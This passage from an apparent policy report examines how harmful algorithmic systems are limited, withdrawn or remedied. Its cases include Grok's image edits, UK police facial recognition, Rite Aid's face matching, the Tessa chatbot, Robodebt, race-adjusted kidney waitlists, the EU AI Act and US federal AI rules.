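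On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. This limit on the subject of the images addressed the failure much more directly than the earlier limit, but its worldwide part covered only Grok's account on X, and the same model was available through other routes.

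Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok's chatbot after the announcement. They uploaded photos of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexualised versions. In many requests, they said the person had not consented or was vulnerable.

| Date of test | Requests | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

The public Grok account on X had largely stopped producing such images by then, so the limit worked where xAI had applied it. The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence that the chatbot itself was improving, because a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Reuters also gave the requests to chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which refused them, so a stricter limit was technically possible.

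The tests also show how hard it is to base this limit on consent. Software can try to detect a real person and revealing clothing, but a photo does not show whether the person in it agreed to the edit. The reporters told Grok that the person had not agreed, which an abuser would have no reason to do. A company can avoid the problem by refusing all such edits of real people, but it would then also refuse people who want to edit their own holiday photos.

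### Britain's plans for police facial recognition

Detroit's limits came from a lawsuit, but the UK government wants to set its own through legislation. Its plans cover searches of stored images and live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition in March 2026.

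The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, promises a law requiring police use of the technology to be "intelligence led and proportionate". Officers would use it only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. According to Rhodes (2026), in *Sarah Jones sets new Uk Government Facial Recognition Safeguards for 2026*, policing minister Sarah Jones said the law would also define what police can use it for, including catching wanted criminals and finding missing people. Jones would not expect police to use it to find someone with an unpaid parking fine, according to both Rhodes and TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws after criticism*.

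Independent testers would have to check each technology for bias by age, sex and race. Police forces would follow a statutory code of practice, and in extreme cases a new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. A separate code would cover businesses, including shops. These measures would provide stronger enforcement than the present mix of laws and police guidance, but none has taken effect yet. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government will include them in its Police Reform Bill.

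How much a limit restricts use depends on its wording. Wanted people could be in the centre of a large city on almost any day, so a limit that requires only that they "could be" there would rule out very little. A police force that had to name a person and give a reason to expect them at that place would have to turn down many more deployments. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether each application is acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money.

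Restricting the cameras to certain crimes also does not reduce the number of people they scan. Even if the watchlist contains only one murderer, the cameras must check every passing face. A narrower list of permitted crimes would therefore not settle the disagreement over scanning. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects on principle, because scanning treats passers-by as suspects. The government gives more weight to arrests, and says that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 between October 2025 and March 2026.

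Essex Police paused its live deployments of the technology without waiting for a law. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says that the force did so before the regulator's audit, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. In March 2026 the regulator was still working with the force to resolve them. A pause protects people only while it lasts, so its value depends on what the force has to show before it starts again, such as the results of a new test on the groups for whom it suspected more errors.

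### Are the excluded people better off?

Excluding a group on which a system fails may create the two-tier service that Liu and colleagues fear. Whether it does depends on what the group gets instead. If n people belong to the group, the number of errors that the exclusion prevents is

n × r × (s − u)

where r is the share of the group that staff recognise and exclude, s is the system's error rate in the group, and u is the error rate without the system. A negative result means that the exclusion adds errors.

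Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. The system is wrong for 30% of the 100 patients with an unusual condition and for 2% of the other 900.

| Error rate of doctors working alone on the group | Share of the group recognised | Effect of the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | Prevents 20 errors |
| 10% | 60% | Prevents 12 errors |
| 10% | 20% | Prevents 4 errors |
| 40% | 100% | Adds 10 errors |

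Even in the last row, the system's published error rate would fall from 4.8% (48 errors in 1,000 cases) to 2% (18 in 900), just as accuracy rises when a system declines hard cases. A hospital should therefore keep counting errors among the people it excludes.

The same test applies outside medicine. If landlords read their records fairly, tenants with vouchers lose little when SafeRent stops scoring them. Teenagers who used a chatbot because they had nobody else to talk to may suffer a real loss when they can no longer use it, though that does not make the chatbot a safe substitute for a friend or a counsellor.

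Excluding a group also gives the developer less reason to fix the system, because it no longer hears complaints from that group and its sales may not suffer. An end date for the exclusion would help if the developer had to show by then either that the system works for the group or that the alternative is as good. SafeRent's agreement similarly requires independent validation of any new score.

### Cases that nobody recognises in time

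The table also shows that an exclusion does little if staff recognise only a fifth of the group. Some groups are easy to recognise, such as hips with metal implants, which the fracture detector sets aside automatically. Deformed hips are harder to recognise, because a doctor may notice the deformity only by reading the film that the system was supposed to read. If a doctor has to examine every film first, the system saves less time.

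Staff will also exclude some people by mistake. Suppose they wrongly exclude 5% of the other 900 patients in the example, and doctors working alone are wrong about 5% of those excluded instead of 2%. These exclusions then add one or two errors. That is small compared with the benefit when staff recognise most of the group, but it cancels about a third of the benefit when they recognise only 20%.

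Some exclusions require knowing in advance which people the system will misjudge. A lender, for example, can't exclude the applicants a credit model would misjudge without already knowing who they are. A rule based on a visible trait associated with the failure, such as the type of x-ray machine or a missing record, may exclude many of the people the system misjudges, but it also excludes people for whom the system works well.

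When dangerous cases are hard to recognise but safe ones are not, an organisation can block everyone by default and admit only approved users. O'Brien and colleagues call this an allowlist, as distinct from a blocklist, which excludes named users. A chatbot company that treated every user as under 18 until they proved otherwise would no longer have to identify each teenager. In the earlier example, the 100,000 minors whom the age model missed would lose access unless they could pass the check, but all nine million adults would have to prove their age.

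## When should a system be withdrawn, and what is done for people already harmed?

Sometimes limiting a system's use is not enough, and the organisation has reason to withdraw it, temporarily or permanently. The case for withdrawal is strongest when the harm is grave and no other remedy has reduced it to a tolerable level. It can also be strong when nobody can measure the risk, because the organisation then cannot tell whether a repair has worked. Amsterdam stopped its Smart Check welfare model when its team could not rule out discrimination. Withdrawing a system prevents it from doing further harm, but can hurt people who rely on it and does nothing for those already harmed.

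### Rite Aid's face-matching system

From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to spot customers it suspected of earlier thefts or other trouble. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said the company ran the system in hundreds of stores with a watchlist of tens of thousands of images. Many were of poor quality and came from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The system produced thousands of false matches. Employees who trusted the alerts followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. CBS News reported that one employee searched an 11-year-old girl.

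Some of the errors were obvious from the alerts alone. According to the FTC, Rite Aid staff in the Bronx, New York, added a photo in May 2020 that set off more than 1,000 alerts over the next several months, 99% of them around Los Angeles. In one five-day period, the system reported a single person more than 900 times in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. A weekly count of alerts per photo would have exposed both faults, but the FTC said Rite Aid neither tested the system's accuracy before using it nor tracked its false matches. False matches were also more likely at stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were.

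Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It told The Record that it had used facial recognition in only a "small group of stores" and had stopped more than three years earlier. The settlement therefore mainly governs whether Rite Aid can use the system again. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans the company from using facial recognition in its shops or on its retail websites for five years.

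The order also sets conditions for any biometric surveillance that the ban does not cover. Rite Aid may not use such a system without reliable scientific evidence that its outputs are likely to be accurate. It must also stop using the system if it has reason to believe that errors could cause substantial harm and it cannot promptly eliminate the risk. The evidence requirement, unlike a hard-stop threshold, also rules out a system that nobody has tested properly, so a company cannot keep one running by avoiding measurement.

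### What deleting a model achieves

The order gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete its customers' photos and videos, along with any data, models or algorithms derived wholly or partly from them. The company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. It also had to find the other companies that had received the material, tell them to delete it and ask for written confirmation.

If Rite Aid had deleted only the images, it could have kept using the models trained on them, because a trained model still works after its data are gone. If regulators required only data to be deleted, a company could collect photos unlawfully, train a model on them and keep the model. Kilpatrick Townsend, a law firm, notes that the FTC has required companies in other privacy cases to delete technology built on ill-gotten data. Deleting a model also stops the company from selling it or using it for something else.

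A deletion order does not stop the company from training a new model on data it collects lawfully, and the developers still know how they built the first one. Copies may also remain. The Rite Aid order did not require the company to contact government bodies, so a police force that had received a photo could keep the photo. A supplier's general face-matching software would not have to be deleted either, unless the supplier had built it partly from Rite Aid's images.

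Deletion also cannot undo a search or a public accusation. The FTC's summary of the order lists no compensation for customers, and the duty to notify people of action taken against them applies only to future alerts. Deleting the records may make redress harder, because those records can be the best evidence of which people staff wrongly stopped. A regulator that wants both deletion and redress should have the company identify those people before it deletes the records.

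### Tessa and the closed helpline

In May 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) closed a helpline it had run for more than 20 years and planned to offer a chatbot called Tessa instead. Nearly 70,000 people used the helpline in the year before it closed, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*.

Michigan Public (2023) reported that researchers had designed the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, but that AI features added later led it to give weight-loss advice. It told people to eat 1,000 fewer calories a day and measure their fat with calipers, according to AusDoc's *Chatbot for patients with eating disorders shut down after delivering harmful advice*. Such advice could make an eating disorder worse. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) recounts that when a user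 described her conversation with Tessa on Instagram, a NEDA vice-president accused her of lying and later retracted the accusation.

*National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA took its chatbot, Tessa, offline less than a week after announcing that it would replace its helpline staff. This was clearly right, given the advice Tessa had offered, but it left people who would once have used the helpline with neither service. NEDA's main mistake was closing the helpline before it knew whether Tessa could safely replace it. Tessa was also a prevention programme, which made it a poor substitute for staff who talked to people already in distress.

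In *Statement 40*, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks agencies to work out what depends on an AI system before retiring it, and which alternatives would keep the service going. Agencies should do this before the old service closes, while its staff are still there.

### Do doctors lose skills they may need again?

Even if an organisation keeps its staff, they may do worse without the system than they did before they had it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres began using AI that points out suspicious growths on the screen. They then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it, so doctors who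 had become used to the AI still did some examinations unaided.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 patients whom doctors examined without AI, either in the three months before it was introduced or in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network). After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

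The random assignment does not settle the cause, because the main comparison is between two periods and workloads or the mix of patients may also have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The study also cannot show whether doctors would regain their skill if the AI were permanently withdrawn. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of another study a reassuring signal. The Polish result is a good reason to test doctors without AI periodically, but weak evidence of how much skill they lose.

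Loss of skill affects how soon withdrawal pays off. Suppose a faulty system leads to h serious errors a month, staff working without it would make u, and switching back causes T extra errors while they relearn the old procedures. If the developer needs n months to repair the system, stopping it for that time prevents

n × (h − u) − T

errors. In this invented example, h is 10 and T is 10. Staff who are in practice make six errors a month, and those out of practice make eight.

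| Time until the repair | Staff in practice | Staff out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Prevents 2 errors | Adds 4 errors |
| 6 months | Prevents 14 errors | Prevents 2 errors |
| 12 months | Prevents 38 errors | Prevents 14 errors |

If a repair is three months away, the hospital should stop using the system only if its staff have kept in practice at working without it. The hospital could keep u low by regularly having staff handle some cases unaided. But this calculation gives every error the same weight, and it does not apply to a system that breaks the law. An agency has to stop such a system even if the alternative is slower or less accurate.

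### Why organisations abandon algorithms

Few organisations seem to withdraw a system on the basis of such a calculation. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 government systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand that agencies had cancelled, paused or banned. In 31 cases, one reason was the agency's own doubt about whether the system worked. Criticism or protest by civil society groups was a factor in 26 cases, critical journalism in 24, legal action in 19, and governments' own concerns about privacy, bias or fairness in only 13.

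Of the 61 systems, 31 were already in use when agencies stopped them. Eighteen of those ended after a government review or legal challenge, and 17 involved critical or investigative press coverage. Redden and colleagues found their cases through experts, the press and public documents, so they probably missed systems that agencies dropped quietly.

The reasons for abandoning a system look different inside organisations. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, examined 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents and surveyed people who build or manage AI. The survey produced 17 cases. In five of them, the organisation kept developing a system after the respondent thought it should have stopped.

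| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Limited money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |

Problems during development, such as poor data or weak performance, came up in 14 of the 17 survey cases. The survey is tiny, but its contrast with the incident database makes sense, because such a database mostly records scandals about systems already in use, while many projects end before the public hears of them. Chappidi and Singh suggest that critics could therefore be more effective if they also pointed out what a harmful system will cost to maintain or defend in court.

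Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had led at least one organisation to abandon the system. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were easier to abandon than algorithms that other procedures depended on. When US courts struck down algorithms that allocated home care, officials rushed to find another way to assess people. Court cases also took years. Lawyers in Idaho spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to get a settlement. Some projects continue even when they don't work. The University of Eastern Finland reports that generative AI projects in public administration often continue because the arguments for them make them hard to stop.

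### Systems that come back

An agency that cancels a contract usually ends only its own use of the system. PredPol sold software that predicts where crimes will happen. According to Johnson and colleagues, one month after Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company renamed itself Geolitica and replaced the slogan "The Predictive Policing Company" with "Data-Driven Community Policing". It still had contracts with dozens of other cities. In 2023 SoundThinking, another police technology company, acquired Geolitica's intellectual property. SoundThinking still maintains versions of the algorithms.

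Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases from their count because the system had returned or never fully stopped. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but later resumed operations in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its applicant-screening software but kept the rest. Many survey respondents expected their organisations to revisit abandoned projects when they had more time or staff.

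Bringing back an abandoned system can be reasonable if the developer has fixed the fault, as Epic tried to do with its second sepsis model. It is harder to defend if only the name or the customer has changed. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations state the conditions under which they would reconsider an abandoned system. A buyer could then ask for evidence that the new version meets those conditions.

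### Decisions already made

Correcting or withdrawing a system affects only future decisions. Past decisions remain in force as debts, refusals or places on a waiting list until somebody reopens them. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied that involved a deployed system, nobody reopened past decisions. For example, employers did not reconsider rejected job applications. UK exam boards were an exception. After protests, they replaced the grades an algorithm had adjusted and used teachers' assessments instead.

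Payments were also rare. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people after an algorithm cut their home care, but hundreds of others in a similar position got nothing. None of the organisations compensated people for psychological or other non-financial harm.

To correct a wrong decision, someone has to find the people affected, work out what the decision should have been, and restore what they lost or compensate them for it. Two large programmes, in Australia and the United States, tried to do this in different ways.

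### Robodebt's averaging error

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to find people it believed it had overpaid in welfare. The scheme took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over time, but entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. They claim benefits only while out of work and report their income correctly. In this simplified example, the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200.

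| For each fortnight on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Correct benefit at that income | $600 | $200 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $400 |

The person's yearly income is 13 × $2,000, or $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. Over 13 fortnights on benefits, the scheme would claim a debt of $5,200 from someone who owed nothing. A person who earned $1,000 every fortnight but reported none of it while claiming would owe that same amount. Both have the same yearly total, so only records for each fortnight can distinguish an honest claimant from one who hid income.

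The robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, was twice told to repay more than $14,000. In November 2020 the government agreed to repay $751 million in unlawfully collected debts and to pay $112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. It also agreed not to pursue invalid debts, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* puts this first settlement at more than $1.8 billion, which probably includes cancelled debts as well as payments.

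A refund with interest does not make up for the harm people suffered while they were without the money. SBS reported that some people went hungry and some died by suicide. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, later uncovered evidence that had not been considered in the first settlement. The claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay more.

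The second Robodebt settlement provides $475 million in compensation, up to $60 million for administering the settlement and up to $13.5 million for legal costs, according to Services Australia (2025), the agency that pays welfare benefits. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, more than six years after Robodebt ended. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment can be at most $3,800. People had to register to be paid, which probably excluded some who had moved, died or wanted no more letters about Robodebt.

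### Waiting time for a kidney

Doctors estimate how well someone's kidneys work from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in their blood. This estimate is called eGFR, and a lower number means worse kidney function. For years, common formulas gave Black patients a higher eGFR than other patients with the same creatinine level, age and sex. A kidney specialist told HCPLive that the adjustment came from studies that found higher creatinine levels in Black people.

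In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. Waiting time is a major factor in who gets a kidney, according to the OPTN, the national transplant network. The race adjustment therefore made some Black patients start building up waiting time later.

If the adjustment raises estimates by 16%, a Black patient whose eGFR would otherwise be 18 gets 20.9, which is above the cutoff of 20, and does not qualify. They qualify only when their unadjusted eGFR falls to 20 ÷ 1.16, or about 17.2. If it falls by two points a year, they start building up waiting time about 1.4 years later than a patient with the same kidney function whose estimate is not adjusted.

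In July 2022 the network banned formulas that include race. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that the ban did not help Black patients already on the list, because their waiting time still started from the old estimates. In January 2023 a second policy required hospitals to search their records for Black candidates whose eGFR had been above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or lower without it. The network then backdated these candidates' waiting time to the date of that eGFR test, according to SRTR, a registry of transplant data.

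HealthDay (2026), citing a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, reported that 21,119 candidates had been credited with extra waiting time by June 2025. The credits totaled 51,061 years, with a median of 1.7 years and an average of about 2.4 years per candidate. Waits for a kidney average three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so the extra time could move a candidate well up the list. UNOS reported that 506 people with restored time received a transplant in the first six months. Some of them would probably have received one anyway.

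To estimate the policy's effect, Khazanchi and colleagues compared trends before and after it among 181,314 candidates, 31% of them Black.

| Change in transplants per 1,000 listings | Black candidates | Other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| When the policy began | +5.3 | +0.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Each month afterwards | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The later decline was the same in both groups, so it probably had a common cause and does not show that the policy was wearing off. If the number of kidneys had stayed the same, the increase for Black candidates would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for other candidates. Other candidates' transplant rate did not measurably fall when the policy began, although a small loss could be hard to detect. The study did not assign the policy at random, so another change in early 2023 could explain part of the increase.

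The remedy also depended on old test results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients at one transplant centre who were eligible for restored waiting time.

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| Lacked the required laboratory records | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| No longer on the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

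Almost as many patients missed out on extra time for lack of records as received it. A missing test doesn't show whether the old formula delayed a patient. The network could have given these patients an estimated amount of extra time, though some might have received too much or too little.

The kidney policy made hospitals look for the people affected, whereas the second Robodebt settlement waited for them to register. It also restored patients' place in the queue while a transplant was still possible. But it covered only people who had reached the waiting list. Patients who were never referred because of the old formula had no waiting time to correct, and a specialist told HCPLive that getting onto the list remains the challenge.

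## Who can carry out a remedy, and who can order one?

The US transplant network could restore kidney patients' waiting time because it ran the waiting list and could order hospitals to search their records. Few organisations that discover a fault have that much control. Different parties usually hold the powers to repair a system, stop its use and compensate people.

| Party | What it can usually do | What it usually cannot do |
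|---|---|---|
| Developer | Change the target, retrain, withdraw the product from every customer | See what happened to people after each output |
| Deployer | Add human review, limit or stop its own use, reopen past decisions | Change the model |
| Regulator | Demand records, order correction or withdrawal, impose fines | Repair the model itself |
| Court | Order changes or a ban, award compensation, enforce a settlement | Act before someone brings a case |
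| Affected person | Complain, appeal, sue | Find out that an algorithm was involved |

A deployer that sees a model fail often cannot change the model itself and needs the developer, which does not see the failure, to do so. Researchers at the University of Michigan could count the sepsis cases that Epic's first model missed, but only Epic could replace the model's faulty labels. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, a company called X2AI built Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot used by the charity NEDA. NEDA could take Tessa offline, but it would have needed X2AI to repair it.

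Rare faults are even harder to deal with. If one appears once a year at each of 100 hospitals, every hospital may attribute its case to bad luck. The developer could recognise the pattern, but only if the hospitals report their cases. A deployer can ask for a contract that requires both sides to share error reports, though a small clinic has little bargaining power with a large supplier.

### The EU's chain of duties

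The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers and deployers of high-risk systems to tell each other, and a public authority, about serious problems. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so this requirement could apply if an employer buys a program that ranks job applicants and a manager notices that it nearly always puts older applicants last.

The developer's duties start before the sale. Under Article 9 it must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, test the program and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. It must continue this work for as long as the program is in use. Article 14 requires a design that lets a person understand the program's limits, override its rankings and stop it.

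Article 26 requires the employer to put competent staff in charge of that oversight. An employer with reason to think the program endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the developer and the national authority. Article 72 requires the developer to collect data on how the program performs after the sale, and customers can provide some of that data.

Under Article 73, the developer must report serious incidents to the authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or ten if someone has died. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as age discrimination laws, count as serious incidents. If the program does not meet the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires the developer to immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Article 79 lets the authority order any of these steps and set a deadline of no more than 15 working days.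 If the developer still does nothing, the authority can ban the program from the national market.

A remedy often depends on a deployer that notices the problem and is willing to report it. An employer may be reluctant, because suspending its ranking program means reading the applications itself, and its report may help rejected applicants sue. A deployer that tries to repair the system may also take on the developer's legal duties, because Article 25 of the EU AI Act transfers them to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system. A hospital that wanted to retrain a model on its own patients' data would have to check whether retraining counts as a substantial modification.

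### When the EU duties begin

Most of this chain does not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act's general starting date, set in *Article 113*, is still 2 August 2026.

| Articles | Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit and policing | Regulated products, such as medical devices |
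|---|---|---|
| 9, 14, 20 and 26 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 72, 73 and 79 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The duties to monitor systems and report incidents (Articles 72 and 73) probably have little effect so far. They cover only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Its guidance on monitoring plans is not due until September 2027. Article 79 is broader, so authorities can presumably already use it against practices the Act prohibits.

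One such prohibition, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer may not sell a system intended to make such images. It also may not sell one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them, unless the system has reasonable safeguards, which include correcting misuse that people report. But the ban excludes partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual acts, so it may not cover many of the bikini edits that people asked Grok to make.

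Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The European Union extends the exemption to new copies of the same model. The exemption could discourage repairs, since a developer that redesigns an old model to fix a fault may have to meet every requirement. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

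The amendments also give the EU's AI Office sole charge of some systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can make a company's promises binding and reopen the case if the company breaks them. It can also fine a company up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply. Deployers may now process data on race and other sensitive traits where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but the amendments don't require them to look for it.

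### US federal agencies and the stop rule

In the US government, the agency that uses a system also decides whether it is risky enough to need safeguards. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training and a way to appeal. Intelligence agencies and small pilots are exempt.

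An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system if applying it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports where 28 agencies stood after the 3 April 2026 deadline. Some of the results are below.

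| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or stopped every use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Recorded safeguards for 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had safeguards, but listed the monitoring plan and independent review as unfinished |
| Energy | Relabelled two uses as not high-impact |
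| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce and Transportation | Gave no reply and published no updated list |

The rule therefore led some agencies to stop using systems, which voluntary guidance might not have done. But a completed form does not prove that a safeguard works. The agencies that gave no update also run some of the most sensitive systems. Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agents, for example, use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search for their faces in a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

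Waivers were rare. The Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver, which it used to excuse a document search tool from independent review. Agencies have less need of waivers if they can decide that a system is not high-impact. They reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. GovExec (2026) reports that they rated 445 of these as high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. Another 110 were in categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but the agencies decided they were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

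Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. Her test would cover far more systems, including harmless ones, but would be harder to evade. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that DHS avoids the stricter label by saying that a person reviews the output. But under the memo, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

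AI used in hiring can be classified differently in the EU and the United States. The EU lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised in August 2026 that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the stricter US category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

DHS has since given itself a wider exemption. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its own AI rules, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. The waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy,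 so OMB's conditions should still apply to high-impact systems. But outsiders can check this only if the department publishes what it does, and Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, say DHS has not met even the administration's minimal standards of transparency.

### State rules on insurers and large AI developers

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly through algorithms, and O'Neil's firm helped the state put it into practice. The state's draft testing rule, described in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, begins with race and life insurance. Insurers would first use regressions to measure disparities in denial rates and prices between racial groups. They could account for the type of policy, the size of the death benefit, and the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use.

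If the remaining difference is both statistically significant and substantial, the insurer must investigate further and may then have to remedy it. Suppose a large insurer denies 10% of 100,000 white applicants and 10.5% of 100,000 Black applicants. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may be too small to require further investigation. If a small insurer denies 10% of 200 white applicants and 15% of 200 Black applicants, the gap is ten times as wide but could easily be due to chance. The small insurer would not have to investigate further unless the regulator combined several years of its data.

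The result also depends on which factors insurers may account for. If they may account for credit scores, the test could show a smaller racial gap, because Black and Hispanic people have lower scores on average. It is a policy question, not a statistical one, whether credit scores fairly explain part of the gap or reflect past discrimination.

California and New York have laws requiring the largest AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws are about catastrophic risks, such as losing control of a powerful model, so they would not cover a biased tenant score or a missed fracture. Reporting an incident does not fix the system, and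 officials who receive a report may need other powers to order a change.

### What discrimination settlements required

Most of the people in this report's cases would have to rely on older laws against discrimination and unfair business practices. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) analysed 15 US lawsuits, complaints and investigations that used such laws against algorithms. It lists seven as settled by May 2025, although elsewhere it describes one of those, against Navy Federal Credit Union, as ongoing. Five were pending, one was closed, one was dismissed, and an investigation of Apple's credit card found no unlawful discrimination.

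The settlements required very different remedies. Meta had to correct who saw its housing ads, SafeRent had to stop scoring tenants with vouchers, and Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on facial recognition. Customers accused the insurer Allstate of charging minorities too much through its credit scoring. Allstate denied the claim but agreed in 2007 to adopt a new pricing algorithm. The settlement documents do not describe how Allstate developed the algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell from them how much fairer it was.

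Missing information weakened several of the cases. Regulators can demand a company's records, but Chien and colleagues say that companies often hand over incomplete ones, either because they kept poor records or because they are deliberately withholding some. Allstate had no data on its customers' race, so the lawyers could not identify and notify the people covered by the settlement. By contrast, the law requires mortgage lenders to publish data on their lending, and applicants used an analysis of those data in their case against Navy Federal. The 15 cases are not a complete or representative set, because many state and agency records are hard to search.

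### Do outside orders produce better remedies?

The case for outside orders is strongest when a remedy has drawbacks for the organisation. Meta's system made ads more expensive, and it worked much better where the settlement set targets than where Meta used it voluntarily. British police chiefs voluntarily raised their face-matching threshold, then reversed the change the next month. A binding order would at least have required them to get permission first. Outside pressure is also often the only way people get compensation.

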